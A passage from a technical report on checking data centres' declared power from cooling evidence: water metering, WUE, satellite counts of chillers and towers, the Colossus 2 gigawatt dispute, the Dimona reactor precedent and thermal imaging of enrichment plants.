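None of these changes is unusual. Three cycles is well within the operating range of many towers, and a rise of 0.08 in the latent share is a little over half the difference between the mild day and the humid day in the weather table. A makeup meter alone therefore can't confirm a declared figure to within 10%.

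### Measurements that remove the ambiguity

A meter on the blowdown pipe would distinguish a drop in cycles of concentration from the other two explanations, because blowdown would be 1,330 cubic metres instead of 1,040 if cycles had dropped. Subtracting the metered blowdown from the makeup water gives evaporation plus any drift and leaks.

Measuring conductivity is a cheaper way to do this. Dissolved minerals help water carry electric current, so the ratio of conductivity in the tower water to conductivity in the makeup is a close estimate of C. The Department of Energy tells federal agencies to check this ratio, and Power Magazine, a trade publication for power plants, reports that operators commonly control blowdown by conductivity. Many towers will therefore already have a sensor and a record of its readings. The estimate has some error because treatment chemicals add to conductivity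 and scale formation removes minerals from the water. Testing samples for chloride, which rarely forms scale, gives a better value if the operator doesn't dose the tower with chlorine-based chemicals.

Using both methods can also reveal unmetered water loss. A blowdown meter doesn't register a leak from the basin, but the leak lowers the conductivity. If the blowdown meter implies four cycles and the conductivity ratio implies three, water is leaving by a route that the meter doesn't cover.

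Extra heat and a higher latent share raise evaporation and blowdown by the same amount, so only weather data can tell them apart. The checker needs hourly temperature and humidity, preferably from a sensor beside the tower's air intake, and must calculate the latent share for each hour. A monthly average is a poor substitute because the most water evaporates in the hottest hours.

If the makeup meter is accurate to 2%, the conductivity ratio to 5%, and the calculated latent share to 5%, the three errors combine to about 5.6% at four cycles, or 5 to 6 MW at a 100 MW site. Most of that comes from the latent share, so a better water meter would hardly help. A heat meter on a loop that warms by 10 K could have an error of about 1.4%, as the earlier calculation found. The water method is less precise, but its errors have different causes, so agreement between the two methods is harder to fake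 than either reading alone.

An operator could also exploit the ambiguity. Improving the water treatment and raising C from 4 to 9 would let a site reject 118.5 MW while taking in the same 3,790 cubic metres of water a day as it did at 100 MW. A checker who accepted the declared value of C would see nothing wrong. To make a 70 MW site look like a 100 MW one, the operator could waste water through the blowdown valve until C fell to about 2.1. An independent conductivity reading would expose either deception.

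The position of the makeup meter matters too, because a site's water connection also supplies toilets, kitchens and humidifiers, and some towers receive water that never passes through the utility's meter. The Department of Energy lists condensate from air conditioners, treated wastewater and water already used elsewhere as possible sources. Talukder, Bin Rahim and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Bits and Drops*, simulated rainwater collection at data centres across the US and found that it could replace as much as all of the cooling water in places with enough rain. At a site that used only rainwater for cooling, a checker who relied on the utility's bill would conclude that the tower removed almost no heat.

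If a site stores water in a tank, a meter on the supply side may not show when the tower uses it. *Maximizing Compute Capacity in AI Data Centers* (2026) models a site whose operator refills the tank at one time and draws from it at another. A tank of 10,000 cubic metres would hold more than two and a half days of makeup for the 100 MW tower, so a daily supply reading could be far from what the tower used that day. A meter between the tank and the tower avoids this error. Filling the closed loops for the first time has little effect. *Estimating data center water use* (Masanet, 2026), a review of 31 studies, puts this at no more than 1.5 million litres for the chilled-water loop of a site with 100 MW of IT equipment, which is less than half a day's makeup for the tower.

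For a US federal building, much of this evidence may already exist. The Department of Energy's *Water Evaluation Data Collection Form* (2020) covers whether the tower's makeup water is metered, the tower's cycles of concentration, the size of the chillers and the percentage of capacity the system uses. It also requests a full year of meter data. Commercial sites vary more in what they record and whom they share it with.

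### Coolers that use water only in hot hours

In a facility with evaporative air coolers, also called adiabatic coolers, water use does not show how much heat the servers produce. These coolers spray water into air, or draw air through wet pads, to cool the air before it reaches the servers or the outdoor coils of a cooling system. The servers' heat then leaves as warm air. The water removes only the excess heat from the incoming air, so water use depends on how hot the day is and how much air the fans move.

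A 100 MW hall cooled by outdoor air that warms by 12 K as it passes through the servers needs about 8,280 kg of air a second. If the operator wants the air entering the servers to be no warmer than 25 °C, the coolers evaporate about 123 cubic metres of water an hour when it is 35 °C outdoors, slightly more than the cooling tower in the worked example. At 30 °C outdoors they use half as much, and below 25 °C they use none, although the servers produce 100 MW of heat in every case.

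On a cool day, a water reading of zero is consistent with any power figure. On a hot day, the reading rises with the load only if the airflow does too. If the fans moved twice as much air and it warmed by 6 K instead of 12 K, the site would use twice the water for the same 100 MW. A checker would therefore have to know the airflow, but anyone who can measure the airflow and the air temperature on both sides of the servers can calculate the heat without the water reading.

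Many other coolers can run either wet or dry. ASHRAE describes air-cooled units that use wet pads only in certain summer periods and run fully dry below about 10 to 21 °C, depending on the design. Closed-circuit towers, which spray water over coils containing the cooling fluid, can also switch off the spray. Their name can be confusing, and Masanet warns analysts that "closed-loop" heat rejection can still consume water.

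Water use can depend more on when the spray runs than on the load. Zhang and colleagues modelled the same cooling job with the spray starting at different outdoor temperatures. Over the year, the median site used 1.21 litres per kilowatt-hour of IT energy when the spray started at 1 °C, 0.37 when it started at 20 °C, and 0.03 when it started at 30 °C. An operator could therefore hide additional servers by running the equipment dry for longer, though this would use more fan power. The checker would need a log of the hours when the spray ran, and would learn nothing about power from water use in the other hours.

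### Water usage effectiveness

Companies rarely publish evaporation figures for individual towers. They are more likely to publish water usage effectiveness (WUE), the litres of water a site uses per kilowatt-hour of IT energy, normally over a year. Dividing a site's water use by its WUE gives its IT energy, so WUE seems to offer a shortcut.

But the definition of water use varies. According to Masanet, the ISO/IEC standard has one category of WUE that counts all the water entering the site and another that subtracts water the site passes on for certain kinds of reuse. Some companies report withdrawal, the water they take in, while others report consumption, the part they don't return. If the servers in the worked example draw 80 MW, the site's WUE is 1.98 by withdrawal and 1.48 by consumption. Confusing the two would make the estimate of IT power a third too high or a quarter too low.

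The published values vary much more than that.

| Site or group | WUE, litres per kWh |
|---|---|
| Amazon, company average, 2024 | 0.15 |
| Meta, company average, 2023 | 0.18 |
| Microsoft, company average, reported in 2025 | 0.30 |
| All US data centres, 2023 estimate | 0.36 |
| One medium-sized site in Maryland, over a year | 1.3 to 2.5 |
| Large sites in Singapore, median, 2021 | 2.2 |

Brand and To (2026) collected these figures in *In Hot Water*, a critique of the metric. EPRI cites reported values from 0.1 to 9.0. A cooling tower at two cycles on the desert day, serving a site that used as much power on overheads as on computing, would reach only about 6.7, so a value of 9.0 probably includes some other use of water or an error in the energy figure.

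Company averages are low because they include many sites that use little or no water for most of the year. Evaporating 0.15 litres removes only about a tenth of a kilowatt-hour of heat, so Amazon's average doesn't describe a site with towers running all year. Neither does the US average. The correct IT power in the worked example is 80 MW. Dividing its 3,790 cubic metres a day by the US average of 0.36 litres per kilowatt-hour would give 439 MW, while using EPRI's example value of 2.8 for a site with water-cooled chillers would give 56 MW.

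The newest survey of the largest companies isn't much more help. *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency*, which the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey published on his website in 2026 with funding from Amazon Web Services, covers the top 20 data-centre operators. Seven reported no WUE. The other thirteen reported both PUE and WUE, but some based WUE on water withdrawal, some based it on consumption, and some didn't make clear which they used.

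The Maryland site's WUE nearly doubled between its lowest and highest values within one year, so a checker who applied even the site's own annual average to a single month could badly overestimate or underestimate the power draw.

### Why a declared WUE cannot check declared power

Suppose a site's servers draw 90 MW, but the operator declares 80 MW. The site takes in 3,840 cubic metres of water a day, so its true WUE is 1.78 litres per kilowatt-hour. The operator calculates WUE from the declared energy instead and publishes 2.0. A checker who divides the metered water by 2.0 gets exactly 80 MW. Even with accurate water data and correct arithmetic, the check would have produced whatever number the operator declared, because the declared power cancels out.

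This circularity isn't always obvious. The Koomey survey calculates a WUE for Google from the company's reported water withdrawals and electricity use. That is reasonable for comparing companies' efficiency, but combining this WUE with Google's water use would only reproduce its reported electricity use.

Many published water estimates were calculated from power, so they can't be used to check it. Alston and colleagues derive a facility's IT load from its total load and PUE, then multiply by a simulated WUE to get its water use. *Balancing Bits and Drops* also models on-site water as WUE times IT power, and Masanet describes multiplying IT energy by WUE as the general approach to estimating on-site water use. If one of these estimates appears in a planning document and agrees with the declared power, the agreement is not evidence that the declaration is true.

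A declared WUE can still be useful if the checker predicts it independently. From the weather, the conductivity and the site's equipment, the checker could estimate that the WUE should be about 1.78. The published 2.0 would be 12% above that estimate, possibly because the operator understated the energy. But the estimate relies on the tower calculation, which the checker could just as well use to estimate the heat directly.

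### What hourly models can and can't do

Engineers have calculated cooling tower water use hour by hour for decades. In one such calculation, in Engineered Systems, a data centre in Washington, DC, with a constant cooling load of 1,000 tons (about 3.5 MW) and three cycles of concentration could use two or three times as much water in the peak summer months as in winter. The summer of 2002 was unusually long, hot and humid, and the calculated use on the peak day was 353 cubic metres, compared with 318 in a normal year. The load was the same in both years, but the 11% difference is about what an extra 11 MW would cause at a 100 MW site.

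The same figures show why such a model needs testing before use. With ASHRAE's conventional allowance for compressor heat, a 1,000-ton plant rejects about 4.4 MW. But using 318 cubic metres of water a day at three cycles implies about 6 MW, even with a latent share of 1. Either the original calculation included some other heat or one of its inputs was wrong.

*A Dataset for Research on Water Sustainability* (2024) covers 58 US cities hourly from 2019 to 2023. It fits equations to evaporation rates from a cooling tower manufacturer's online calculator. The equations depend on the wet-bulb temperature, the lowest temperature that evaporation can cool air to. In some places, calculated water use per unit of heat varied by as much as 20% within a day. *DCcluster-Opt* also estimates a cooling tower's water use from the wet-bulb temperature and the amount by which the tower cools the water.

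Wet-bulb temperature is convenient, but it doesn't capture all of the weather's effect on evaporation. According to ASHRAE, two days with the same wet-bulb temperature can have quite different evaporation, because the latent share is higher on the hotter, drier day. The dataset paper and Talukder and colleagues both state that more humid weather increases evaporation, whereas Zhang and colleagues found the highest water use in hot, dry regions. For a given air temperature, the energy balance supports Zhang and colleagues. At 32 °C, lowering the humidity from 70% to 30% raises the latent share in the tower example from 0.87 to about 0.99. A checker who used a wet-bulb model in a desert would tend to attribute the extra evaporation caused by dry air to undeclared servers.

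All of these models start with a known load and predict water use. Nobody appears to have published the reverse test, which would estimate a data centre's load from its water meter and compare the result with metered electricity. The method's error in practice is therefore unknown, and the 5.6% above depends on assumed errors in each input.

The dataset paper suggests correcting its equations for a real tower by measuring the tower's heat load, water flow, temperature range and evaporation at a few settings and deriving a multiplier. A checker could do this at a new site while load banks supply the heat, or at an existing site with portable heat meters. A makeup meter, a conductivity sensor and a weather station could then stay in place to track the heat between visits. The checker would need to repeat the comparison in both winter and summer, because a multiplier fitted in one season wouldn't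 reveal errors in the weather correction.

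## What does the size of the cooling plant reveal?

A checker needs access to the site's pipes to meter warm water or makeup water, but chillers, towers and fans usually stand outdoors, so anyone with a sharp enough photograph can count them. The count gives an estimate of cooling capacity, which limits how much power the site can keep using.

### Why capacity sets a ceiling

Suppose a site puts 100 MW of heat into a cooling loop whose plant can remove only 80 MW. The other 20 MW warms the water. If the loop holds 2,000 cubic metres, the water warms by about 8.6 °C an hour, and the servers have to slow down or switch off within an hour or two. The 10,000 cubic metre tank of chilled water from the first section could absorb the extra 20 MW for almost six hours. The plant would then need spare capacity at another time to cool the tank again, so storage could let a site exceed the plant's capacity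 for an afternoon but not for a week.

The ceiling applies only to the heat that passes through the equipment, so the checker has to know what each rating covers. A cooling tower's rating includes the heat from the chillers' compressors, but a chiller's rating doesn't. At the 100 MW site in the first section, chillers rated at 85 MW and towers rated at 96 MW would both be exactly large enough.

Cooling capacity puts a ceiling on a site's power draw, which exposes exaggeration much better than understatement. If a company claims to run 1,000 MW of equipment and has cooling for 350 MW, the claim is false unless some cooling is out of sight. But an operator who wants to evade a limit would declare too little power. If a site declares 65 MW and has cooling for 100 MW, the checker learns only that the operator can't be hiding more than 35 MW.

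### Why the ceiling is loose

A site that needs 20 chillers might have four spares, and all 24 look the same from above. The checker has to count every one because the operator could run all 24, so the estimated maximum load is 20% above the design load.

Designers also size equipment for the hottest days. A dry cooler rejects heat roughly in proportion to how much hotter its coolant is than the outdoor air. If the coolant arrives at 45 °C, the difference is 10 K on a 35 °C day and 40 K on a 5 °C day, so the same cooler could in principle reject four times as much heat on the colder day. The pumps and the power supply would probably reach their limits first. Chillers and cooling towers also gain capacity in cool weather, though less than dry coolers do. A ceiling calculated for a hot day therefore holds for a load that runs all year, but not for one that the operator adds in November and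 removes in May.

Operators often install cooling long before the servers need it. According to Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026), two cooling towers at the third building of Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, had their fans by October 2025, and the building probably began operating at the end of June 2026. For those eight months, anyone estimating the building's power draw by counting fans would have overestimated it.

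Those three effects raise the estimate, but cooling that the checker can't see lowers it, which is worse because the site can then exceed the supposed ceiling. The heat might go into a river or through a pipe to a neighbour's plant. The operator might also hire mobile coolers for a few weeks between two photographs. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) suggests that such coolers could make up a shortfall at one of the largest AI sites.

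### How Epoch AI turns a photograph into megawatts

Epoch AI has published a method for estimating a data centre's power from its cooling equipment. It has five steps:

1. Identify the type of equipment, which takes images with a resolution of about 30 centimetres per pixel or finer. At OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, a row of rectangular units with 24 fans each turned out to be air-cooled chillers.
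2. Count the units and the fans on each, and measure the diameter of the fans and the floor area of the units.
3. Estimate the capacity of one unit with a regression, a formula fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. For air-cooled chillers, it predicts capacity from the number of fans. Cooling towers have a separate formula.
4. Multiply by the number of units, then divide by a "cooling overhead" to get IT power, because the equipment also removes heat from power supplies and lighting.
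5. Multiply IT power by peak PUE to get facility power. For the largest cloud companies, the default is 1.2 instead of 1.4.

*xAI's Colossus 2*, by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, counted 119 air-cooled chillers at one site and put their combined capacity at roughly 200 MW, or about 1.7 MW each. For example, a site with 60 such chillers could remove 102 MW of heat. In the first section's example, the chillers removed 85 MW from a building with 80 MW of IT equipment, a ratio of about 1.06. Dividing 102 by 1.06 gives 96 MW of IT power. Facility power is then 115 MW at a peak PUE of 1.2, or 135 MW at 1.4.

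The choice of PUE, which depends on the operator, changes the estimate by 17% on its own. Both estimates exceed the 102 MW of cooling capacity because they include the power used by the chillers' compressors and fans.

### How far off the estimates are

Epoch AI gives three measures of its model's accuracy. The table shows what each would mean for a site that the model estimates at 100 MW.

| Basis | Range for the true value |
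|---|---|
| Product specifications, which vary with the operating point | 50 to 200 MW |
| Sites with another figure to compare against (estimates were 77 to 118% of it) | 85 to 130 MW |
| Range that should hold 80% of the time | 71 to 140 MW |

The first row concerns cooling capacity and the other two mostly concern IT power. Epoch AI says it hasn't seen errors as large as a factor of two in practice. The second row probably makes the model look more accurate than it is, because Epoch AI tuned it on those same sites after finding larger errors at first. Some of the comparison figures are also estimates, based on the number of chips. The third row, a factor of 1.4 either way, is the best guide for a new site, though one estimate in five should fall outside that range. By comparison, the heat meter in the earlier example had an error of about 1.4%.

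Combining several kinds of evidence improves the estimate. Epoch AI had six estimates of the facility power of each building at Abilene, some from reports of its power capacity and others from the cooling and chip models. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch chose 147. Epoch trusts the chip model more than the cooling model. The chip model multiplies the number of chips by the server power per chip, then by 1.14 to account for the rest of the IT equipment. But the number of chips usually comes from the company, so when the company's declaration is in doubt, the less accurate cooling estimate may be the only independent one.

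Backup generator capacity is another possible check, because operators often install enough to run the whole site. Epoch AI warns that the largest AI sites increasingly have much less backup than that, so a checker can't treat generator capacity as an upper limit on the site's power draw.

### A capacity that was right and a power that wasn't

Epoch AI's model produced its best published result for a building at Google's Omaha site. An aerial image shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gave them a total capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 15 MW per fan.

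A permit document gives the nominal water flow as 144,480 US gallons a minute, about 9,100 litres a second. By an industry convention, three gallons a minute correspond to one "cooling tower ton", which is 4.396 kW of heat. That flow corresponds to 48,160 tons, or 211.7 MW of heat, which is within 1% of the model's estimate. If Epoch AI used this building to tune the model, that would explain some of the agreement.

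The permit also doesn't list a heat flow. The convention is to assume that the tower cools the water by 10 °F (5.6 K), but a tower that cooled the same flow of water by half as much would reject half the heat.

That may explain why the building appears to use so much less power than its towers could handle. Epoch AI's page on the site puts each finished building at 79 MW of IT power. At a peak PUE of 1.2, that is 95 MW of facility power, so the towers have 2.2 times the capacity the building would need. The water might cool by only about 2.5 K, or Google might have installed many spare towers or towers for servers that haven't arrived. The 79 MW figure could also be too low. If Google declared 95 MW for this building, the cooling towers would be consistent with that, but also with 150 MW or 200 MW.

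### Equipment misread or out of sight

Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for evaporative cooling towers. The researchers applied their formula for such towers and got 1.5 GW, which they recognised as unrealistic for a building of that size. They later learned that the equipment was air-cooled and evaporated no water.

The two types can look alike from above, since both have rows of large fans, but a fan on a wet unit removes much more heat. In the cooling-tower example in the previous section, each kilogram of air gained 45 kilojoules, mostly by taking up vapour. Air that warms by 15 K in a dry cooler gains only about 15 kilojoules per kilogram, so a fan that moves the same amount of air removes a third as much heat. The error was noticeable at Fairwater because it gave an absurd result. At a smaller installation, a threefold error might give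 an estimate of 90 MW instead of 30 MW, which would still be believable. Epoch AI sometimes uses drone video and thermal images to identify the equipment, and a permit would also identify it.

The method doesn't work at all on Amazon's standard data-centre building, which has no obvious fans outside. Epoch AI says its model doesn't cover the building's cooling, although such a building can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium AI chips. The researchers expect the design to become less practical as chips produce more heat in less space. Amazon owns one of the two largest AI data centres in the Epoch AI database, so this gap affects a major operator.

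An inspector on the ground could avoid most of these mistakes, but would still have to find all the equipment. The maker's plate on each unit identifies the model, and the maker's data sheet gives its capacity at several temperatures, so the inspector wouldn't need the regression. An agreement could also lower the ceiling by having inspectors seal the valves on spare units. The operator could break a seal in an emergency and report it. If a site had 24 chillers of 1.7 MW and inspectors sealed four, the ceiling would fall from about 41 MW to 34 MW.

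### The claimed gigawatt at Colossus 2

In early 2026, people used cooling equipment as evidence in a public dispute over a company's stated power figure. On 17 January, Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2, the data centre his company xAI (now SpaceXAI) was building in Memphis, Tennessee, was operational. He called it the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world" and said it would grow to 1.5 GW in April.

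Two days later, Epoch AI posted that the site was running but probably wouldn't reach 1 GW until May. It found too little cooling to run 550,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips at full power, even in winter. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* (2026), which reproduces both posts, gives the site's cooling capacity as 350 MW.

The conclusion doesn't depend on a precise estimate of cooling capacity. According to Epoch AI, SpaceX's S-1, the document a US company files before it sells shares to the public, later put the site's first cluster at about 110,000 chips and 210 MW, or 1.9 kW per chip. At that rate, 550,000 chips would need about 1,050 MW, three times the estimated capacity of the visible cooling. For the claim to be true, roughly two thirds of the cooling would have had to be out of sight. Even if the true capacity was double the estimate, the site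 could have cooled only 700 MW.

The filing supports the sceptics. It describes clusters of 210 and 220 MW, followed by an expansion of more than 400 MW. Epoch AI matched these to dated images and concluded that only the first cluster was running in January.

| Date | What the site had | Estimated IT power |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 121 air-cooled chillers, enough for 200 MW | not yet running |
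| October 2025 | Gas turbines and batteries apparently connected | 239 MW |
| January 2026 | More chillers, one array of dry coolers almost complete | 239 MW |
| April 2026 | First array operating, second half built | 490 MW |
| June 2026 | Cooling for about 850 MW of IT power | 946 MW |

In January, the site had 350 MW of cooling and an estimated 239 MW of IT equipment, because xAI was again installing cooling ahead of the servers. Anyone who assumed the cooling was fully used would have overstated IT power by almost half.

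The last column is less independent than it seems. Multiplying the filing's 210 MW by 1.14 gives 239 MW, and doing the same for the first two clusters together gives 490 MW. The 946 MW for June is 1.14 times the 830 MW of server power that Epoch AI derived from the filing. So the published figures appear to come mainly from the company, with the cooling count as a cross-check. In June, that check gave about 850 MW of IT power, and a similar calculation from the gas turbines gave about 900 MW. Both results would be inconsistent with 946 MW if they were strict ceilings, but not if they can be off by a factor of up to 1.4.

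Predicting when a site will reach a given size is harder than checking its current size. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), published two months before Musk's announcement, forecast that Colossus 2 would pass 1 GW of facility power in February. The January post put the date in May. The later estimates put it in June, when 946 MW of IT power would have meant 1.1 to 1.3 GW for the whole facility.

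Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated in early November, still listed the site at 946 MW. Epoch AI has since raised the figure in its database to 1,246 MW of IT power. Musk promised 1.5 GW for April 2026, but that capacity is now projected for February 2027, when Epoch AI expects the site to have about 1,390 MW of cooling plus any mobile coolers xAI brings in.

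The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as one of several ways to monitor future AI agreements. Its author had worked on Epoch AI's project. The federation relied on the same kind of evidence in 2000, in a dispute about a nuclear reactor.

### Dimona: a dispute about cooling towers

The reactor at Dimona, in Israel's Negev desert, has never been open to international inspection. The IAEA lists its thermal power as 26 MW. Outsiders estimating how much plutonium it has made have put its true power as high as 150 MW.

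Doubts about the declared power of Israel's Dimona reactor began with its cooling system. According to Glaser and Miller's *Estimating Plutonium Production at Israel's Dimona Reactor*, the site's director told two visiting American scientists in 1961 that the reactor had three coolant loops of 13 MW each. Two loops would be enough for the declared power, and three could carry 39 MW. A US inspection report held by the National Security Archive, a research library in Washington, describes the reactor as running at 26 MW on two of its three loops. The inspectors were told that all three couldn't run at once. They accepted that this might be true, but thought fairly simple changes to the core and fuel would let the reactor use all its cooling capacity.

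*Israel's Plutonium Production*, by the Wisconsin Project, a US group that works against the spread of nuclear weapons, reports that Israel persuaded France to build the cooling circuit three times larger than a 26 MW reactor needed. The power could then rise to 70 MW without extra circuits that outsiders might notice. If so, the spare capacity was meant from the start to hide a later increase. An operator who planned to understate a data centre's power could likewise install extra chillers and call them spares.

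Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Dimona until 1985 who then gave his account to a British newspaper, said the reactor's power had risen a second time. The Wisconsin Project used the plutonium production he described to calculate a peak of between 100 and 150 MW.

In 2000, the Federation of American Scientists bought new satellite photographs of Dimona and compared them with declassified American ones. No cooling towers had been added since 1971 (Middle East Intelligence Bulletin, 2000). The federation concluded that the reactor's power had probably not increased much since then, which contradicted reports of 150 MW. It estimated that Israel had made enough plutonium for 100 to 200 weapons. The Irish Times' *Satellite sees little growth in Israel's nuclear facility* notes that some experts had previously estimated as many as 400.

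Photographs from 1971 and 2000 can show only that the number of towers didn't increase between those dates. The Wisconsin Project dates the first power increase, to 70 MW, to about 1970, so the towers in the earlier photograph could already have been large enough for it. To find out, an analyst would have to estimate how much heat the towers could reject instead of comparing their number. *Analysis of IKONOS Imagery of the Plutonium Production Reactor at Khushab, Pakistan* (2000), from the Institute for Science and International Security, did use the size of cooling towers as evidence about a reactor that the institute believed could produce about 50 MW.

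The argument also assumes that a tower's capacity hasn't changed if its exterior hasn't. Glaser and Miller point out that Israel could have upgraded the parts inside the towers and the heat exchangers, or added another cooling system. They considered it highly unlikely that the reactor had never gone above 40 MW. Their other four scenarios reached 70 or 140 MW, and they treated 140 MW as a hypothetical maximum. The Institute for Science and International Security (2015) assumed a maximum of 70 MW, and doubted that the reactor had run near 150 MW for more than a fairly short part of its life.

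Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin (2021), in *Plutonium and Tritium Production in Israel's Dimona Reactor, 1964–2020*, extended the comparison to 2021 and again found no new towers. They nevertheless estimated the reactor's power at 39 MW until 1970, 71 MW until 1976 and 86 MW after that. They wrote that the public evidence didn't allow a conclusive analysis of whether the cooling system could have handled these power levels, so they assumed that the necessary upgrades had been possible.

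Both studies by Glaser based their highest figure on Vanunu's description of the plant that extracted the plutonium, not on the cooling system. The earlier study took the average flow through one part of that plant as 35 litres an hour, which implies 36 kg of plutonium a year and a reactor of about 140 MW. The later one used the plant's normal flow of 20.9 litres an hour, which implies about 20 kg a year and 86 MW. Most of the difference therefore comes from the choice of flow rate, which could not be settled from half a century of photographs of the cooling towers.

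The ratings of the coolant loops don't settle the question either. To carry 86 MW, each of the three loops would need to remove about 29 MW, 2.2 times its stated rating. Raising both the water flow and the temperature difference by half would be enough, if the pumps and fuel could handle it. Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin also note that it isn't clear whether the Americans confirmed the reactor's design figures in 1961 or only heard them from their hosts. An inspector with a flow meter and two thermometers on each loop could have measured the reactor's power within a day, though only for that day.

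### When a site's cooling looks like any other building's

At a small site, an observer may not be able to tell from the cooling equipment that there are servers inside. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how detection gets harder as a computing site shrinks. The paper is about finding undeclared sites, but its comparison of site sizes also shows how much undeclared cooling could go unnoticed at or near a declared one. It measures size in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same computing performance.

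| Size | Heat | Typical cooling | Where else it appears in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Towers on 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 m², and 3% of smaller ones |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on a roof or concrete pad | Central chillers on 3% of commercial buildings, with 19% of floor space |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Two to six small cooling units with outdoor condensers | Packaged air conditioning on 43% of commercial buildings, with 58% of floor space |

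A 10 MW site stands out because its cooling plant is unusually large for its building. The servers fit into about 2,000 square metres, and few buildings of that size have a row of cooling towers. At 1 MW, the chillers look like those of a hospital, hotel or supermarket. At 0.1 MW, the whole installation fits in a 12-metre container, and its condensers look like ordinary air conditioning units.

Koopmanschap and Barten support the 10 MW boundary with an automatic classifier that Joshua Clymer built to recognise data centres in satellite images. The classifier found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. These results are very little evidence for where the boundary lies. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they come from a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

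The boundary may also depend on the choice of equipment more than the table suggests. Colossus 2 started with more than a hundred air-cooled chillers and no cooling towers. A 10 MW site built the same way would need about six 1.7 MW chillers, or twelve of half that size spread over several roofs, and a large hospital could have as many. Operators can therefore make a 10 MW site less conspicuous by avoiding towers, though the chillers would use more electricity.

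A small undeclared hall at a declared site is a problem for the same reason. A 1 MW server room could sit under the roof of a campus office building, with a chiller that looks like the office's own. If the rest of the campus drew 100 MW, the room would add 1% to the total, far too little to detect by counting cooling equipment.

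## Can heat output be measured from outside the fence?

Counting fans and chillers shows how much heat a site could give off. To learn how much it is actually giving off, an observer outside the fence has to look for the heat itself in the cloud above a cooling tower, warm water spreading through a river, or infrared radiation from warm surfaces. These signs make it fairly easy to tell that a large site is running, but it is harder to notice a change in its power and much harder to estimate how many megawatts it uses.

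### Is the site running?

Much of the published work comes from nuclear arms control. Zhang and von Hippel (2000), in *Using Commercial Imaging Satellites to Detect the Operation of Plutonium-Production Reactors*, examined whether commercial satellite images could confirm that a country had shut down the plants that made its nuclear weapons material. The study covered gaseous diffusion plants, which enrich uranium by pumping a gas through hundreds or thousands of stages. Like data centres, these plants turn more than 90% of their electricity into heat, which leaves through cooling towers or a body of water. The Portsmouth plant in Ohio typically drew about 1,000 MW, roughly as much as the largest AI sites do now.

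The easiest sign to see is the cloud above a wet cooling tower. It forms when the tower's saturated air mixes with cooler outdoor air and some of the vapour condenses into droplets, and it ends where enough drier air has mixed in to evaporate them. Zhang and von Hippel found these clouds over two Soviet reactors in a declassified American spy photograph from 1971 with a resolution of about 1.8 metres. They concluded that commercial satellites with one-metre pixels could also detect such clouds.

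They then concluded from a February 2000 image of China's Lanzhou enrichment plant that it wasn't operating, because none of its 16 cooling-tower cells had a cloud above it. The same image showed clouds at a coal-fired plant nearby. The weather that morning therefore allowed clouds to form, which makes the conclusion much stronger.

The length of the cloud is a poor indicator of the amount of heat. Zhang and von Hippel calculated the length for one of the Soviet towers on a 20 °C day, with the tower rejecting the same amount of heat in every case.

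| Outdoor humidity | Turbulent air | Neutral air | Very stable air |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50 m | 200 m | 500 m |
| 50% | 20 m | 80 m | 200 m |

Weather alone makes the longest cloud 25 times as long as the shortest. In a desert there may be almost no cloud, so satellites were expected to struggle to confirm a shutdown of Israel's Dimona reactor. An operator can also remove the cloud by mixing outdoor air into the exhaust to lower its humidity by about 10%, although this greatly reduces the tower's cooling ability unless the outdoor air is very dry. A cloud is good evidence that a tower is working, but a missing cloud is weak evidence that the tower is off unless a neighbouring tower has one.

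Infrared images can show where a site discharges warm water. Images of the pond that cooled the Chernobyl reactors showed a clear pattern of warm water before the 1986 accident, and a different one after the reactors stopped. Zhang and von Hippel calculated that a reactor putting 1,000 MW into water that warms by 15 °C would need to dilute the discharge 75-fold, into about 1,200 cubic metres a second, to hide it from a sensor that detects differences of 0.2 °C. By the same arithmetic, a 100 MW data centre whose water warms by 10 °C would need about 120 cubic metres a second, which a medium-sized river can supply. The operator would also have to release the water at depth, through a long pipe with many holes.

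### Portsmouth's roofs: has the power changed?

Bernstein (2001), in *Monitoring Large Enrichment Plants Using Thermal Imagery from Commercial Satellites*, tested whether infrared satellite images could show a partial shutdown at the Portsmouth enrichment plant. The plant had three process buildings, each covering 11 to 13 hectares. According to plant records, operators had shut down 85 to 90% of the stages in one of them, building 326, by 1994. Bernstein compared an image from February 1991, when the building was fully working, with one from March 1994. Both came from Landsat-5, whose infrared pixels are 120 metres wide, so each building covered only eight or nine pixels.

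He expected a strong signal. The air under the ceilings was about 60 °C, and from the heat passing through the roof he calculated that the roof would be 14 °C warmer than the outdoor air on a 4 °C day and 6 °C warmer on a 35 °C day. Landsat-5 could distinguish temperature differences of 0.5 to 1 °C under good conditions, although the supplier's processing of these two images may have raised that threshold to a few degrees.

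The table shows how much warmer each roof appeared than the average of the surrounding scene.

| Building | February 1991 | March 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| 333 | 11.8 °C | 21.7 °C |
| 330 | 11.6 °C | 19.7 °C |
| 326, mostly shut down by 1994 | 11.1 °C | 17.7 °C |

All three buildings stand out clearly in both images. But building 326 looked hotter after most of its equipment had stopped, because a breeze was cooling the roofs in 1991 and the air was calm in 1994. Bernstein estimated that a wind of 6.7 metres a second could lower the roof temperature by about 15 °C, and that sunshine could raise it by 10 to 15 °C. Either effect is as large as the plant's own effect on roof temperature.

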